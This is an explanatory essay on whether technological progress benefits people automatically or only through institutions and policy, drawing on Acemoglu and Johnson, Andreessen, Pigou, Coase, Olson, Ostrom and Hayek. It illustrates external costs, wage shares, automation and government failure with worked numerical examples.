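# Does Technology Improve Lives by Itself, or Only Through Institutions and Government Policy?

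## The two views and what would count as evidence

People have argued since the first factories about whether new technology improves life by itself. The automatic view is that technological progress, working through markets and private problem-solving, improves most people's lives without deliberate public action. The institutional view is that progress benefits people broadly only when societies build institutions that spread its gains and limit its harms. An institution here means a lasting set of rules, such as property law, or an organisation that makes or enforces such rules, such as a court, a union, a regulator or a public school system.

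In 1899 the American car industry employed a few thousand people and built 2,500 cars. By 1929 Ford and General Motors were each selling about 1.5 million a year. No law required anyone to make or buy cars, and the industry's growth raised wages across the economy, even for workers with little schooling.

Eli Whitney's 1794 cotton gin, which strips the seeds from cotton fibre, helped make the United States the world's largest cotton exporter. It also made slavery harsher as plantations spread across the South. The enslaved people who picked the cotton gained their freedom through a civil war and, in 1865, the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, not through any improvement to the machine.

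*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, uses both the cars and the gin as examples, though it argues for the institutional view. Hardly anyone denies that both kinds of case exist, but people disagree about which is typical and why.

### The case for leaving technology alone

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is the boldest recent statement of the automatic view. Andreessen says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can last as a source, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited.

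Andreessen argues that technology raises wages. In a market, he says, employers pay workers according to what they add to output, which economists call marginal productivity, and technology increases what each worker can add. Falling prices help too, he argues, because a cheaper product amounts to a raise for everyone who buys it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create, while the other 98 per cent goes to society. That estimate does not show how the 98 per cent is divided among everyone else, including weavers put out of work by the power loom.

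Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology causes. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He accepts a role for the state, and says that markets produce the wealth that pays for basic research, welfare programmes and defence. He sees no conflict between profit and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He opposes central planning, monopoly, regulatory capture and, above all, the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should show a technology to be safe before they release it.

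Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, had developed that last point at book length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that inventors generally should not need officials' permission before they try something, and that anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance should have to show why. One reason he gives is that people learn what a technology does by using it and making mistakes, and they usually adapt. Another is that bans do unseen harm, since no one can point to the customers who would have liked a forbidden product. His main example is the Internet, which US rules closed to commercial use until about 1990.

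Thierer's rule is a presumption with exceptions. He told Jared Meyer in an interview that a compelling case of serious harm, such as a drug with dangerous side effects, can justify a restriction. For most other problems he prefers education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

### The attack on the productivity bandwagon

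Acemoglu and Johnson agree that people today live far better than their ancestors did three centuries ago, and that science and technology are a vital part of the reason. But they deny that the gains were shared automatically. They dispute the belief, which they call the "productivity bandwagon," that when new machines make businesses more productive, the businesses expand, hire more people and bid up wages, so everyone benefits. They break this process into two steps and argue that either can fail.

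The first step, from higher productivity to more demand for workers, can fail because employers hire according to how much one more worker would add, and that can stay flat or fall while output per worker rises. In an old joke, a future factory employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, yet the owner has no reason to hire a second man or give the first a raise. Similarly, a popular new car model makes a carmaker want more welders and painters, while a robot that welds and paints makes it want fewer, though both raise output per worker.

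The second step, from demand for workers to higher pay, depends directly on institutions. A slaveholder who wants more labour can use force instead of wages, so the cotton gin could enrich planters while worsening the lives of the enslaved. An employer without rivals need not pay more either, and under eighteenth-century British law, workers were often jailed for leaving to take a better job. Pay also depends on bargaining when a firm earns more than the normal return on its capital. American baseball owners took in growing television revenue in the 1950s and 1960s, but players earned little until they found ways to bargain harder from the late 1960s.

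The two economists conclude from this that shared prosperity emerged "because, and only when", people pushed technology and the division of its gains away from arrangements that served a narrow elite. Their own account of the car industry doesn't fit well with "only when", because wages rose with the car boom before 1929, and the United Auto Workers strike they use to illustrate worker power came in 1937. But Henry Ford introduced a minimum wage of five dollars a day in 1914, and they presume he did so partly to reduce the risk of strikes, so worker power may have mattered before the union arrived. The economist Prakash Loungani, reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund, describes its argument more loosely: technology raises workers' productivity by "accident or choice", and workers must then win their share. That version allows for luck and fits the car industry better.

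Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, is enthusiastic about technology but supports the institutional view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wrote the essay as a reply to Andreessen, with whom he agrees on many points. He points to a century of rising life expectancy so large that even the world wars show up only as dips, and he thinks delaying technology by a decade would be very harmful. But he disagrees with Andreessen about how the problems technology causes get fixed. He writes that the next generation of technology often fixes problems caused by the last, but only through deliberate effort, as with the ozone layer and city smog. He also doubts that pursuing profit will by itself lead to the technologies most worth having. The effort he has in mind involves engineers, philanthropists, businesses and public debate as well as governments.

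### Positions in between

Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, calls his stance "solutionism", the view that problems are real, including those that technology creates, and that people can solve them if they set out to, often through private invention. In an interview with Thierer in *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*, Crawford says that progress is neither automatic nor inevitable and takes choice and effort. Yet he shares much of Thierer's suspicion of regulators. When Thierer asks which policies to change, Crawford mostly lists rules to remove or loosen, including the US ban on supersonic flight over land and the requirement that a new drug be shown effective as well as safe before approval.

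In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defends a more cautious view. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. He thinks nobody can defend a confident forecast that it will, because nobody can foresee which technologies will appear, so he defends a modest version with four claims. First, technology could play this role. Second, whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on collective human action, including the goals people choose and the institutions they build. Third, believing this makes people more likely to act in ways that bring it about. Fourth, people should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it. The third claim is the weakest, because Danaher supports it with studies of individuals, such as patients with HIV or breast cancer who did better when they believed they could influence their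 health, and such studies are weak evidence about whole societies.

Danaher's account of how a society selects ideas is more useful here. Markets select ideas that make money, democracies select ideas that majorities like, science selects ideas that survive testing, and legal systems select ideas that comply with their rules. None selects directly for what makes lives better. On this account, a market is one institution among several, with its own limitations.

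### Three questions, and two kinds of institution

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether technology creates gains, who receives them, and whether its harms get repaired. The cotton gin, for example, created large gains, but slaveholders took most of them, and the harm lasted until a war and a constitutional amendment ended it.

The two camps largely agree about how technology creates gains. Acemoglu and Johnson do think some inventions barely raise productivity, such as the self-checkout till, which mostly moves the work of scanning from cashier to customer. Johnson also told Bruce Edwards (2025), in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap*, that a country needs good institutions to become a leader in technology. Acemoglu and Johnson disagree with Andreessen about who receives the gains, since he expects competition to pass them on and they do not. Buterin and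 Thierer differ mainly over how to fix problems. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, Buterin's life-expectancy chart is good evidence that large gains reached most of the world, but it cannot show whether they came from goods sold in shops or from public waterworks.

Government policy is also distinct from other deliberate institutions. A government passes statutes, levies taxes, funds research and runs agencies. Unions bargain, courts decide who must pay for an injury, standards bodies publish specifications that firms adopt, and professions discipline their members. The baseball players got their money by bargaining, without a statute fixing their pay. Thierer's preferred remedies, including lawsuits and self-regulation, mostly belong with these other institutions, so he criticizes regulators but still relies heavily on institutions.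 Acemoglu and Johnson's remedies include the labour movement and civil society as well as regulation. A reader could accept that technology needs institutions and still doubt that it needs many new laws.

Institutions and government policy partly overlap. Courts are part of the state, and unions depend on laws that let them organise and strike. A study showing that unions raised pay therefore supports the institutional view directly, but it supports a role for government policy only to the extent that policy made the unions possible.

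### Is the institutional view a truism?

In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that the basic claim of *Power and Progress* is too obvious to argue about, because everyone knows that the camera that connects friends in different cities can also help a government spy on its citizens. Daniel Sarewitz (2024) argues in *Economists Being Economists* that Acemoglu and Johnson repeatedly say some bad outcome was not inevitable, but that it does not follow that any particular better outcome was achievable.

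The objection holds against the bare statement that choices matter, but not against more specific claims. Andreessen says that technology drives wages up and that 300 years of history prove it, while Acemoglu and Johnson say that wages rise only under certain conditions. They cannot both be right, and wage records can help to decide between them. To meet the objection, the institutional side has to say which institutions made a difference and how much. A finding that a union raised its members' pay by 2 per cent differs from a finding of 30 per cent, although both would show that choices matter.

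Smith also objects that Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so whoever ends up with a disputed loaf of bread must have had the power. No outcome could count against a theory based on that definition. A fair test needs an institution that researchers can identify separately from its supposed results, such as a law with a date or a union with a membership list.

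The economist Dean Baker objects from the opposite direction. In his review of the book for CEPR, a Washington think tank, he complains that Acemoglu and Johnson treat rising inequality as the natural result of markets and technology, and policy as a later correction. But patents and copyrights are policy. Baker argues that Bill Gates became rich from software because the government punishes people who copy it without permission. The US government paid Moderna to develop a Covid vaccine and then let the company keep monopoly control over it, which by Baker's count created five billionaires. Trade rules exposed factory workers to foreign competition while shielding doctors. In Baker's view, a market economy has no preset rules, so there is no baseline without institutions.

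Thierer's own *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022) supports this by listing what entrepreneurs need from policymakers: the rule of law, courts, property rights, contracts and free trade institutions. The car boom had similar supports, as well as public roads.

A defender of the automatic view can reasonably reply that contract law existed long before the car, and nobody wrote it to steer the car industry. The defender can then restate the view as a claim that, given stable general rules of property and contract, technology improves most lives without further action aimed at particular technologies. This claim is testable and more modest than Andreessen's rhetoric. Patents fit it badly, because lawmakers decide how long they last and what they cover, and Baker himself allows that there might have been less progress without them. Given Baker's argument, the useful comparison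 is between one set of rules and another, for example a factory town with a union and one without, under the same property law.

### Before, after and otherwise

The simplest way to judge a law is to compare conditions before and after it, but the comparison can mislead when something else changes too. In 1351, soon after the Black Death, the English Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which ordered workers to accept the wages customary before the plague. Real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, still rose, because the plague had made workers scarce and this affected wages more than the statute did. By a before-and-after comparison, the statute would appear to have raised the wages it was meant to hold down. Paul Seabright, reviewing *Power and Progress* in the TLS (2024), notes that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the plague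 and began to fall again more than a century later, when population grew.

Thierer's Internet example has the same weakness. He treats the growth of online business after the network opened to commerce as a measure of the harm done by the earlier ban. The World Wide Web and the first popular browsers arrived within the same few years, while personal computers were getting cheaper, so we can't infer from that growth how much harm the ban did, though it surely did some.

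Both comparisons lack a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law, institution or technology under study. Researchers can't observe this, so they have to estimate it, and their choice of alternative can determine the conclusion. Danaher makes this point about optimism in general, since how good the present looks depends on which possible world it is compared with. Sarewitz's complaint adds the requirement that the alternative be one that people at the time could have reached.

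Comparing countries offers one imperfect test. Smith observes that China and Bangladesh industrialised with later versions of the textile machines that Acemoglu and Johnson blame for poor wages in early industrial Britain. Chinese garment workers' pay soared, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. This is good evidence that the machines alone did not determine how workers fared, but it does not show what did, because export markets, population growth, available technology and labour law also differed.

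A natural experiment gives a closer stand-in. In a natural experiment, a law or technology reaches some places or groups before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can compare them. Suppose two similar towns each have 100 deaths a year from dirty water. One passes a filtration law and its deaths fall to 70, while deaths in the other, which has no law yet, fall to 85 over the same years. Subtracting the second town's drop of 15 from the first town's drop of 30 gives an estimated effect of 15 fewer deaths a year, rather than the 30 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

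That subtraction is fair to both views, because the fall in deaths in the town without the law includes whatever private invention, rising incomes and changing habits achieved unaided, which is the process the automatic view relies on. If deaths there had also dropped to 70, the law's estimated effect would have been zero. The method depends on the timing of the law, though. If a town acts first because it is the worst hit, deaths in the two towns were probably already following different trends. The method also can't isolate the effect of unions over a whole century, because there was no second Britain that went through the Industrial Revolution without them.

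Researchers must also decide what to count. The Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on a technology policy blog, concedes that neither supporters nor critics of precaution have a widely shared definition of technological harm. Researchers can agree fairly easily to count deaths, but working conditions are harder. A weaver quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson objected in 1834 to the power loom's maddening noise and the discipline of the factory, neither of which would appear in a table of wages.

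## What economic theory predicts when nobody intervenes

Economists can explain fairly exactly how an invention can benefit people its inventor never thought about. This requires only general rules of property and contract and several firms selling the same thing, not goodwill or a law aimed at the invention. Economists use the same theory to explain where this process fails and why a government that tries to fix it may do more harm than good.

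### How a cost saving reaches buyers

Suppose twenty mills make identical cloth for $10 a bolt, including a normal return on the owners' money, and sell it for $10. One mill buys a machine that cuts its cost to $8. It can keep charging $10 and earn an extra $2 a bolt, or charge $9.90 and take customers from the other nineteen. The other owners see its profits or lose customers to it, and buy similar machines. From then on a rival can undercut any mill that charges more than $8, so the price falls to about $8. The first mill earns high profits for a while, but after that the $2 saving goes to buyers.

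Arthur Pigou described the same process in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He wrote that when inventors can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, their extra reward passes very quickly to the public through lower prices. Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create fits this prediction.

Pigou also argued against counting the losses of firms with old equipment as a cost of progress to society. Suppose an old mill has already paid for its looms and spends $7 a bolt on wages and yarn. At a price of $10, it earns $3 a bolt towards the cost of the looms. A new process then makes cloth for $6 a bolt, including equipment, the price falls to $6, and the old mill closes. Its owner loses $3 a bolt, but buyers gain $4. The new process can drive out the old one only if its full cost is below the old mill's running cost, so the buyers' gain always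 covers the owner's loss. Pigou added that protecting old equipment would slow invention, because people find improvements by watching the best existing methods in use.

This is a strong argument for leaving technology alone, from the economist best known for proposing taxes on harmful industries. But the argument treats a dollar lost by one person as equal to a dollar gained by another. Weavers whose skills become worthless because of the new process may lose far more than they gain from cheaper cloth.

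The process also depends on three conditions. The first is that rivals can enter the trade and copy the improvement. If the first mill holds a patent on its machine and refuses to license it, the price can stay close to $10. In Jackson and Kanik's mathematical model of AI (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), a single seller charges more than competing sellers would, so firms adopt less AI and total output is lower, though the workers whom AI replaces also lose less.

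Buyers must also be able to judge quality. A mill can save $2 a bolt by weaving thinner cloth. If customers can't see the difference, it undercuts honest mills, which must then copy it or close. Competition then spreads the worse cloth as fast as it would have spread the better machine.

The last condition is that making and using the product doesn't harm anyone outside the sale. Many technologies fail it.

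### When the harm falls on outsiders

Suppose a new process saves a factory $5 a unit on 100,000 units a year, or $500,000. Its smoke does $8 of damage a unit, or $800,000 a year, which is $80 for each of 10,000 neighbours. Society is $300,000 a year worse off. Any neighbour could sue, but nobody does because a lawsuit costs $500 and would recover only $80. A filter costing $2 a unit would end the damage.

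The damage is an external cost, meaning harm that a product or process does to people who neither buy nor sell it, and that its price therefore leaves out. The table shows the result per unit for each of the factory's three options, with and without an $8 charge on each unit made without a filter.

| What the factory does | Its gain with no charge | Its gain with an $8 charge | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
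| Keeps the old process | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses the new process without a filter | $5 | −$3 | −$3 |
| Uses the new process with a filter | $3 | $3 | $3 |

The factory does best by polluting unless it faces the charge, which makes fitting the filter its best option. Society then gains $3 a unit, or $300,000 a year. A rule requiring the filter would have the same result.

Competition makes the problem worse. If several factories use the process, they pass the $5 saving on to buyers, just as the mills did. A conscientious owner who fits a filter then has costs $2 higher than everyone else's and loses customers. So conscientious owners can't solve the problem unless buyers will pay extra for a cleaner process.

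Officials often don't know what a filter costs, but a charge equal to the $8 of damage leads the factory to the right choice whatever the filter costs. A $3 charge would also have persuaded this factory to fit the filter, but it would fail if the filter cost $6. Society would then do best with the old process, since the new one would lose $1 a unit with the filter and $3 without it. A $3 charge would leave the factory polluting at a profit of $2 a unit, while an $8 charge would make it go back to the old process.

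Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. Pigou's examples of external costs included smoke that forced townspeople to spend more on laundry and artificial light, and motor cars that wore out roads other people paid for. He noted that Britain already partly applied his principle by taxing petrol and car licences and spending the money on roads.

Firms also have too little reason to do work that mostly benefits others. Suppose basic research costs $100 million and produces discoveries worth $300 million to the world, but the firm that pays for it can charge for only $60 million of that. The firm won't do the research, although everyone together would gain $200 million. Basic knowledge is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it once it exists and it is hard to charge anyone for it. Pigou called research the most important case of an unpaid benefit.

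Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, argues that Pigou was more careful than later economists, who often treated any external cost as a reason for the state to act. In a 1935 lecture, Pigou said that the issue was one "of more or less" state action, rather than whether the state should act at all, and that it had to be settled separately for each part of the economy. He also thought economists could rarely measure the effects of a policy and had to rely on "instructed guess-work".

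### Bargaining instead of taxing

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase made the most influential challenge to the case for taxes. He argued that economists had misdescribed the problem by asking only how to restrain the person who does the harm. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so a judge has to decide which harm is worse.

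Coase then considered what happens if the two sides can bargain at no cost. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs the rancher $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the rancher gives up that $3 by adding the steer. Either way, the rancher adds the steer only if it brings in more than $3 beyond its other costs. The law therefore determines who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

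Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a tax would not. Suppose a farmer earns $2 a year from a field after costs, and a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage there. The rancher, who must pay for the damage, can offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty, and both gain. If the rancher had to pay but the two didn't bargain, the farmer would keep planting the field because he would be compensated for the trampled crops.

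The neighbours in the smoke example could in principle make a similar deal. The filter costs $200,000 a year, which is $20 per neighbour, and it would save each of them $80. If each paid the factory $30, everyone would be better off and no official would need to act.

But Coase recognized that bargaining is costly in practice. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and these costs often exceed what a deal is worth. He considered several alternatives. A firm can sometimes buy the surrounding property, so that it bears the damage itself. A government can impose a rule. Or everyone can put up with the harm, which is the best choice when every remedy costs more than it saves.

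In the smoke example, the filter prevents $800,000 of damage for $200,000, so a rule that makes the factory fit it is worth $600,000 a year. If writing and enforcing that rule cost the government $700,000 a year, society would be better off living with the smoke. Coase believed economists tended to overestimate the advantages of regulation. But he also thought regulation was especially likely to help with smoke, because smoke usually affects so many people that bargaining costs too much.

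The number of victims matters as much as the total damage. If the factory had only ten neighbours, each losing $80,000 a year, each would have good reason to spend $500 on a lawsuit. The remedies that Thierer prefers, such as common-law suits, therefore work best when a few people suffer large losses that they can trace to a known source, and work badly when a technology does a little harm to many people. Lawyers can combine small claims into one case, but only where the legal system allows it.

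### Why large groups often fail to act

Even if negotiating were free, the neighbours might not get the filter built. Once the factory installs it, every neighbour breathes clean air, including those who paid nothing. Each can therefore keep the $30 and expect the others to pay. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others.

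Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made this the basis of a general theory. Olson argued that in a large group, rational, self-interested people won't organise to pursue a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed they would. Olson thought each person needs a separate reason to contribute, which may be compulsion, such as a tax, or a benefit that only members receive, such as cheap insurance from a union. He concluded that most unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive.

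Small groups are more likely to solve such problems, because one member may gain enough to act alone. If a hotel loses $300,000 a year to the smoke, it will pay the whole $200,000 for the filter, and its neighbours will get clean air for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He expected small groups to do something, though usually less than would be best for all their members.

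Olson's theory underestimates how much people cooperate. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argues that larger groups often act more easily because they have more resources and more people who might contribute. Among 10,000 neighbours there may well be a retired lawyer who hates smoke, or a business as badly affected as the hotel, and a few such people may be enough for the group to act.

*Beyond Markets and States*, based on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, reviews a large body of evidence on shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In laboratory experiments, people who were anonymous and could not communicate took too much from a common pool. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, although nothing enforced their promises and standard game theory predicts that talking makes no difference. Studies of irrigation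 in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the belief that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tend to have clear limits on who may use it, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders. These arrangements are institutions, but they often arise without a statute or a government agency. Her work therefore supports the institutional view but weakens the case that the state must supply the institutions.

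It's less clear how far her findings apply to industrial harm. Farmers who share a canal can watch each other, expect to deal with each other again, and all suffer if the canal fails. A factory owner may live far from the smoke and lose nothing if talks break down, so the factory's neighbours have less to bargain with.

### Whether wages follow productivity

Cheaper goods help workers only if their pay holds up. The relationship between pay and productivity starts from simple arithmetic. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. Dividing total pay and total output by the number of workers gives:

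real wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose each worker produces $100 of output and the labour share is 60 per cent, so the average wage is $60. A new technology then raises output per worker by 10 per cent, to $110, but the labour share falls to 54 per cent. The average wage falls by 1 per cent, to $59.40 (0.54 × $110). With that rise in output, the average wage falls whenever the labour share drops below about 54.5 per cent.

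The equation is an identity, so it holds in every economy and cannot explain why the share changes. It also describes an average, which can rise when managers earn more, even if most workers earn less. If rent and bread become more expensive relative to other goods, workers can buy less than the equation implies.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that output per worker can rise while the output added by one more worker falls. Whether this can happen depends on the model. It can't in the widely used Cobb-Douglas model, which fixes labour's share of income, so wages and output per worker always rise by the same percentage. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that more general models allow the share to change, and that workers can end up worse off if their share shrinks enough to outweigh the growth in total income. They follow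 John Hicks in calling a technology "capital-biased" if it lowers labour's share of income and "labour-saving" if it lowers wages outright.

Some theory suggests that such a fall in wages won't last. A machine that replaces workers raises the return to owning machines. People then invest in more of them, and the extra equipment makes workers more productive. If labour and capital are the only inputs, and investors keep building until their return falls back to a fixed interest rate, workers must gain in the long run, because nobody else can receive the benefit.

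That result is probably the best theoretical support for the view that technology raises wages by itself, but it assumes that nothing else is scarce. Korinek and colleagues note that if production also requires land or natural resources, their owners can take the gain, and workers may lose even in the long run. The result also doesn't establish how long wages take to recover, so a weaver in his fifties may not live long enough to benefit.

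### Displaced workers and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that helps explain why labour's share of income changes. It treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this shift the displacement effect, and it reduces labour's share.

Automation also lowers costs, and this productivity effect can raise the demand for workers elsewhere. If new looms make cloth cheaper and sales double, mills need more people to pack, sell and transport it, and customers who spend less on cloth can buy other things. The effect on jobs within an industry depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If each farm worker learns to grow twice as much wheat, farms need fewer workers because people don't eat twice as much bread.

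Technology can also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as repairing looms or designing patterns for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it restores some of labour's share of income.

A simplified version of the model shows how these effects combine. Suppose production always consists of 100 tasks, each earning an equal share of income. People do 60 of them at first, and then machines take over six. In the last row, six new tasks for people also replace six old ones that machines used to do.

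| Case | Output per worker | Tasks done by people | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 | 60 | $60.00 |
| Six tasks automated, output up 10% | $110 | 54 | $59.40 |
| Six tasks automated, output up 20% | $120 | 54 | $64.80 |
| Six tasks automated, output up 10%, six new tasks | $110 | 60 | $66.00 |

Without new tasks, output per worker has to rise by more than 11 per cent for wages to rise. So the automation that most threatens wages is the kind that is barely more productive than the people it replaces. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine does the same job for $19, the employer will buy the machine. The worker loses a $20-an-hour job, while the rest of the economy gains only $1 an hour. A machine that did the job for $5 would displace the same worker but free $15 an hour to spend elsewhere, and some of that money would pay for other people's work.

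Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" technology. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that AI will often be so-so. He argues that reorganising a business around AI is hard, so firms will do it only where the benefits are large. The argument is good when adoption is expensive, but it doesn't apply to a cheap machine that an employer can install in an afternoon.

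In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) combine this account with their argument about bargaining. They write that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks or enough extra hiring in related industries, and that even then workers usually have to press for their share. But workers can lose even when their bargaining power is not weak. In Jackson and Kanik's model with competing AI sellers, every worker receives the full market value of their labour, but the pay of workers whom AI can replace still falls because they compete with a product that keeps getting cheaper. The pay of workers who build AI grows faster than the economy, and the pay of workers such as nurses, who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it, grows at the same rate as the economy.

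### Who decides what gets invented

So far this section has taken new technology as given. Directed technical change is the idea that prices, subsidies, taxes and beliefs determine which technologies get invented and how fast. Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Acemoglu later showed that market size can have the opposite effect, encouraging inventors to make tools that help plentiful kinds of workers because those tools have many potential buyers.

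Taxes can influence which machines get invented. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, and payroll taxes bring the employer's cost to $25. A machine that does the same work for $22 an hour saves the employer $3, so engineers have a reason to develop it. Without the tax, the machine would cost $2 more than the worker, and employers would have no reason to buy it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that governments already encourage this kind of invention by taxing labour more heavily than anything else used in production.

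Gans notes that businesses often say they must automate to stay competitive. The mill example partly supports this, since a mill that refused the cheaper machine would lose its customers. Inventors and investors have more freedom at an earlier stage, when they decide which machine to develop and no rival yet has a cheaper one. Gans also reports Acemoglu and Johnson's reply that firms in countries where workers have more power have made different choices and still compete in world markets.

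If the direction of invention can change, a government can try to help workers by steering it, or it can let the market choose and redistribute income afterwards. Korinek and Stiglitz compare these options by imagining a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, W = Σ θᵢuᵢ(cᵢ), where cᵢ is what person i consumes, uᵢ(cᵢ) is the well-being this brings, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. If the planner can move income between people at no cost, the best technology is the one that produces the most, because a larger total allows everyone to have more. If the planner can't move income at all, people consume only what they earn, and choosing a different technology is the only way to help the poor.

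Real governments fall somewhere in between. Suppose one technology gives owners $80 and workers $40, while another gives owners $60 and workers $54. The first produces $6 more in total. If transfers are free, the government should choose the first and move $15 from owners to workers, leaving them with $65 and $55, more than either group gets under the second. But suppose half of every dollar transferred is lost because taxes discourage useful activity and officials must be paid. Raising workers to $54 would then cost owners $28 and leave them with $52, so the second technology would be $8 better for owners and no worse for workers. In this example, redistributing income is better than steering technology only if more than 70 cents of each dollar reaches workers.

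Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in a later version of the paper, likewise find that steering is worth more where the social safety net is less efficient. They also find that as machines reduce the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point redistribution becomes the better policy. This is probably because preserving well-paid work means giving up more output as machines improve. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* presents steering as a way to give societies time to build institutions that can share income without relying on wages.

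Jackson and Kanik favour redistribution from the start. In their model, people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, so taxing wages wastes nothing. The government can let AI spread freely, tax the workers who build it and compensate those it replaces. The tax rate needed to keep the replaced workers as well off as before rises at first, then falls as the economy grows. If all workers are to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Jackson and Kanik therefore disagree with Korinek and Stiglitz largely about how much redistribution costs.

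Steering technology doesn't always reduce output. Korinek and Stiglitz show that when workers have bargaining power, firms may prefer a technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it produces less. A policy that discouraged such choices could raise both wages and output. But picking the right technologies takes a lot of knowledge. For example, if machines and workers need each other in production, the inventions that raise wages most may be those that improve the machines, which most people wouldn't guess.

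### Why governments may do worse

Government failure is public action that makes matters worse, through poor information, delay or capture by interest groups. Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about information in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people use each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less, even though few of them know why the price rose. In his view, a planning office could never gather the same information in time.

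The smoke example shows how much it can cost to misjudge the damage. Suppose the true damage is only $1 a unit and a filter costs $6, but officials believe the damage is $8 and charge the factory that amount. The factory goes back to its old process. Society loses $4 a unit, net of the smoke damage, or $400,000 a year. The mistake may never be noticed, because nobody sees the cheaper goods the factory would have made.

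Hayek's argument is strongest against policies that have officials choose which technologies will succeed. Although Pigou was interested in state action, he too doubted that public servants could forecast demand better than businesses. A rule that requires a particular filter also demands a lot of knowledge, and it gives engineers little reason to find a cheaper method. A charge on smoke requires less knowledge because officials need to estimate only the damage. Ordinary prices cannot supply that estimate, because nobody buys or sells the neighbours' clean air.

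Better information wouldn't help if officials served the wrong people. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Olson's theory explains how this can happen. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 10 million customers $1 a year and gives each of ten firms an extra $1 million a year. The firms will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but customers are unlikely to spend an afternoon fighting it to save $1.

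The people who most need a government's help are often those least able to ask for it, which is a problem for the institutional view. Neighbours who can't organise a lawsuit will also struggle to organise a campaign for a clean-air law. Sometimes the interest group is part of the government. Pigou described town councils that held back electric lighting to protect the gasworks they owned, until national officials overruled some of the councils.

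But a simple theory of capture also predicts too much capture, since it can't easily explain the existing laws that impose costs on a powerful industry to benefit a scattered public. Such laws can pass because voters can punish politicians with little effort, journalists gain readers by exposing harm, and organisations that people join for other reasons can also lobby. Coase was more moderate than Stigler. He described regulators as fallible, "subject to political pressures and operating without any competitive check", and concluded only that regulation won't necessarily do better than the alternatives.

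Another difficulty is that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. When the effects became obvious, millions of people already lived too far from their jobs to do without a car.

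The higher cost of fixing faults after launch can justify either precaution or trial and error. Suppose that fixing a fault in a new product costs $1 million before launch and $50 million afterwards. If the fault has a one-in-ten chance of being real, waiting has an expected cost of $5 million, so engineers should fix it now. But suppose there are a hundred possible faults, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Guarding against all of them would cost $100 million, while waiting and repairing any that prove real has an expected cost of $5 million. Thierer's preference for trial and error makes sense in the second case if people can repair the damage, but much less sense if the harm is permanent. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and policies that people can later change at low cost.

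### What theory leaves to measurement

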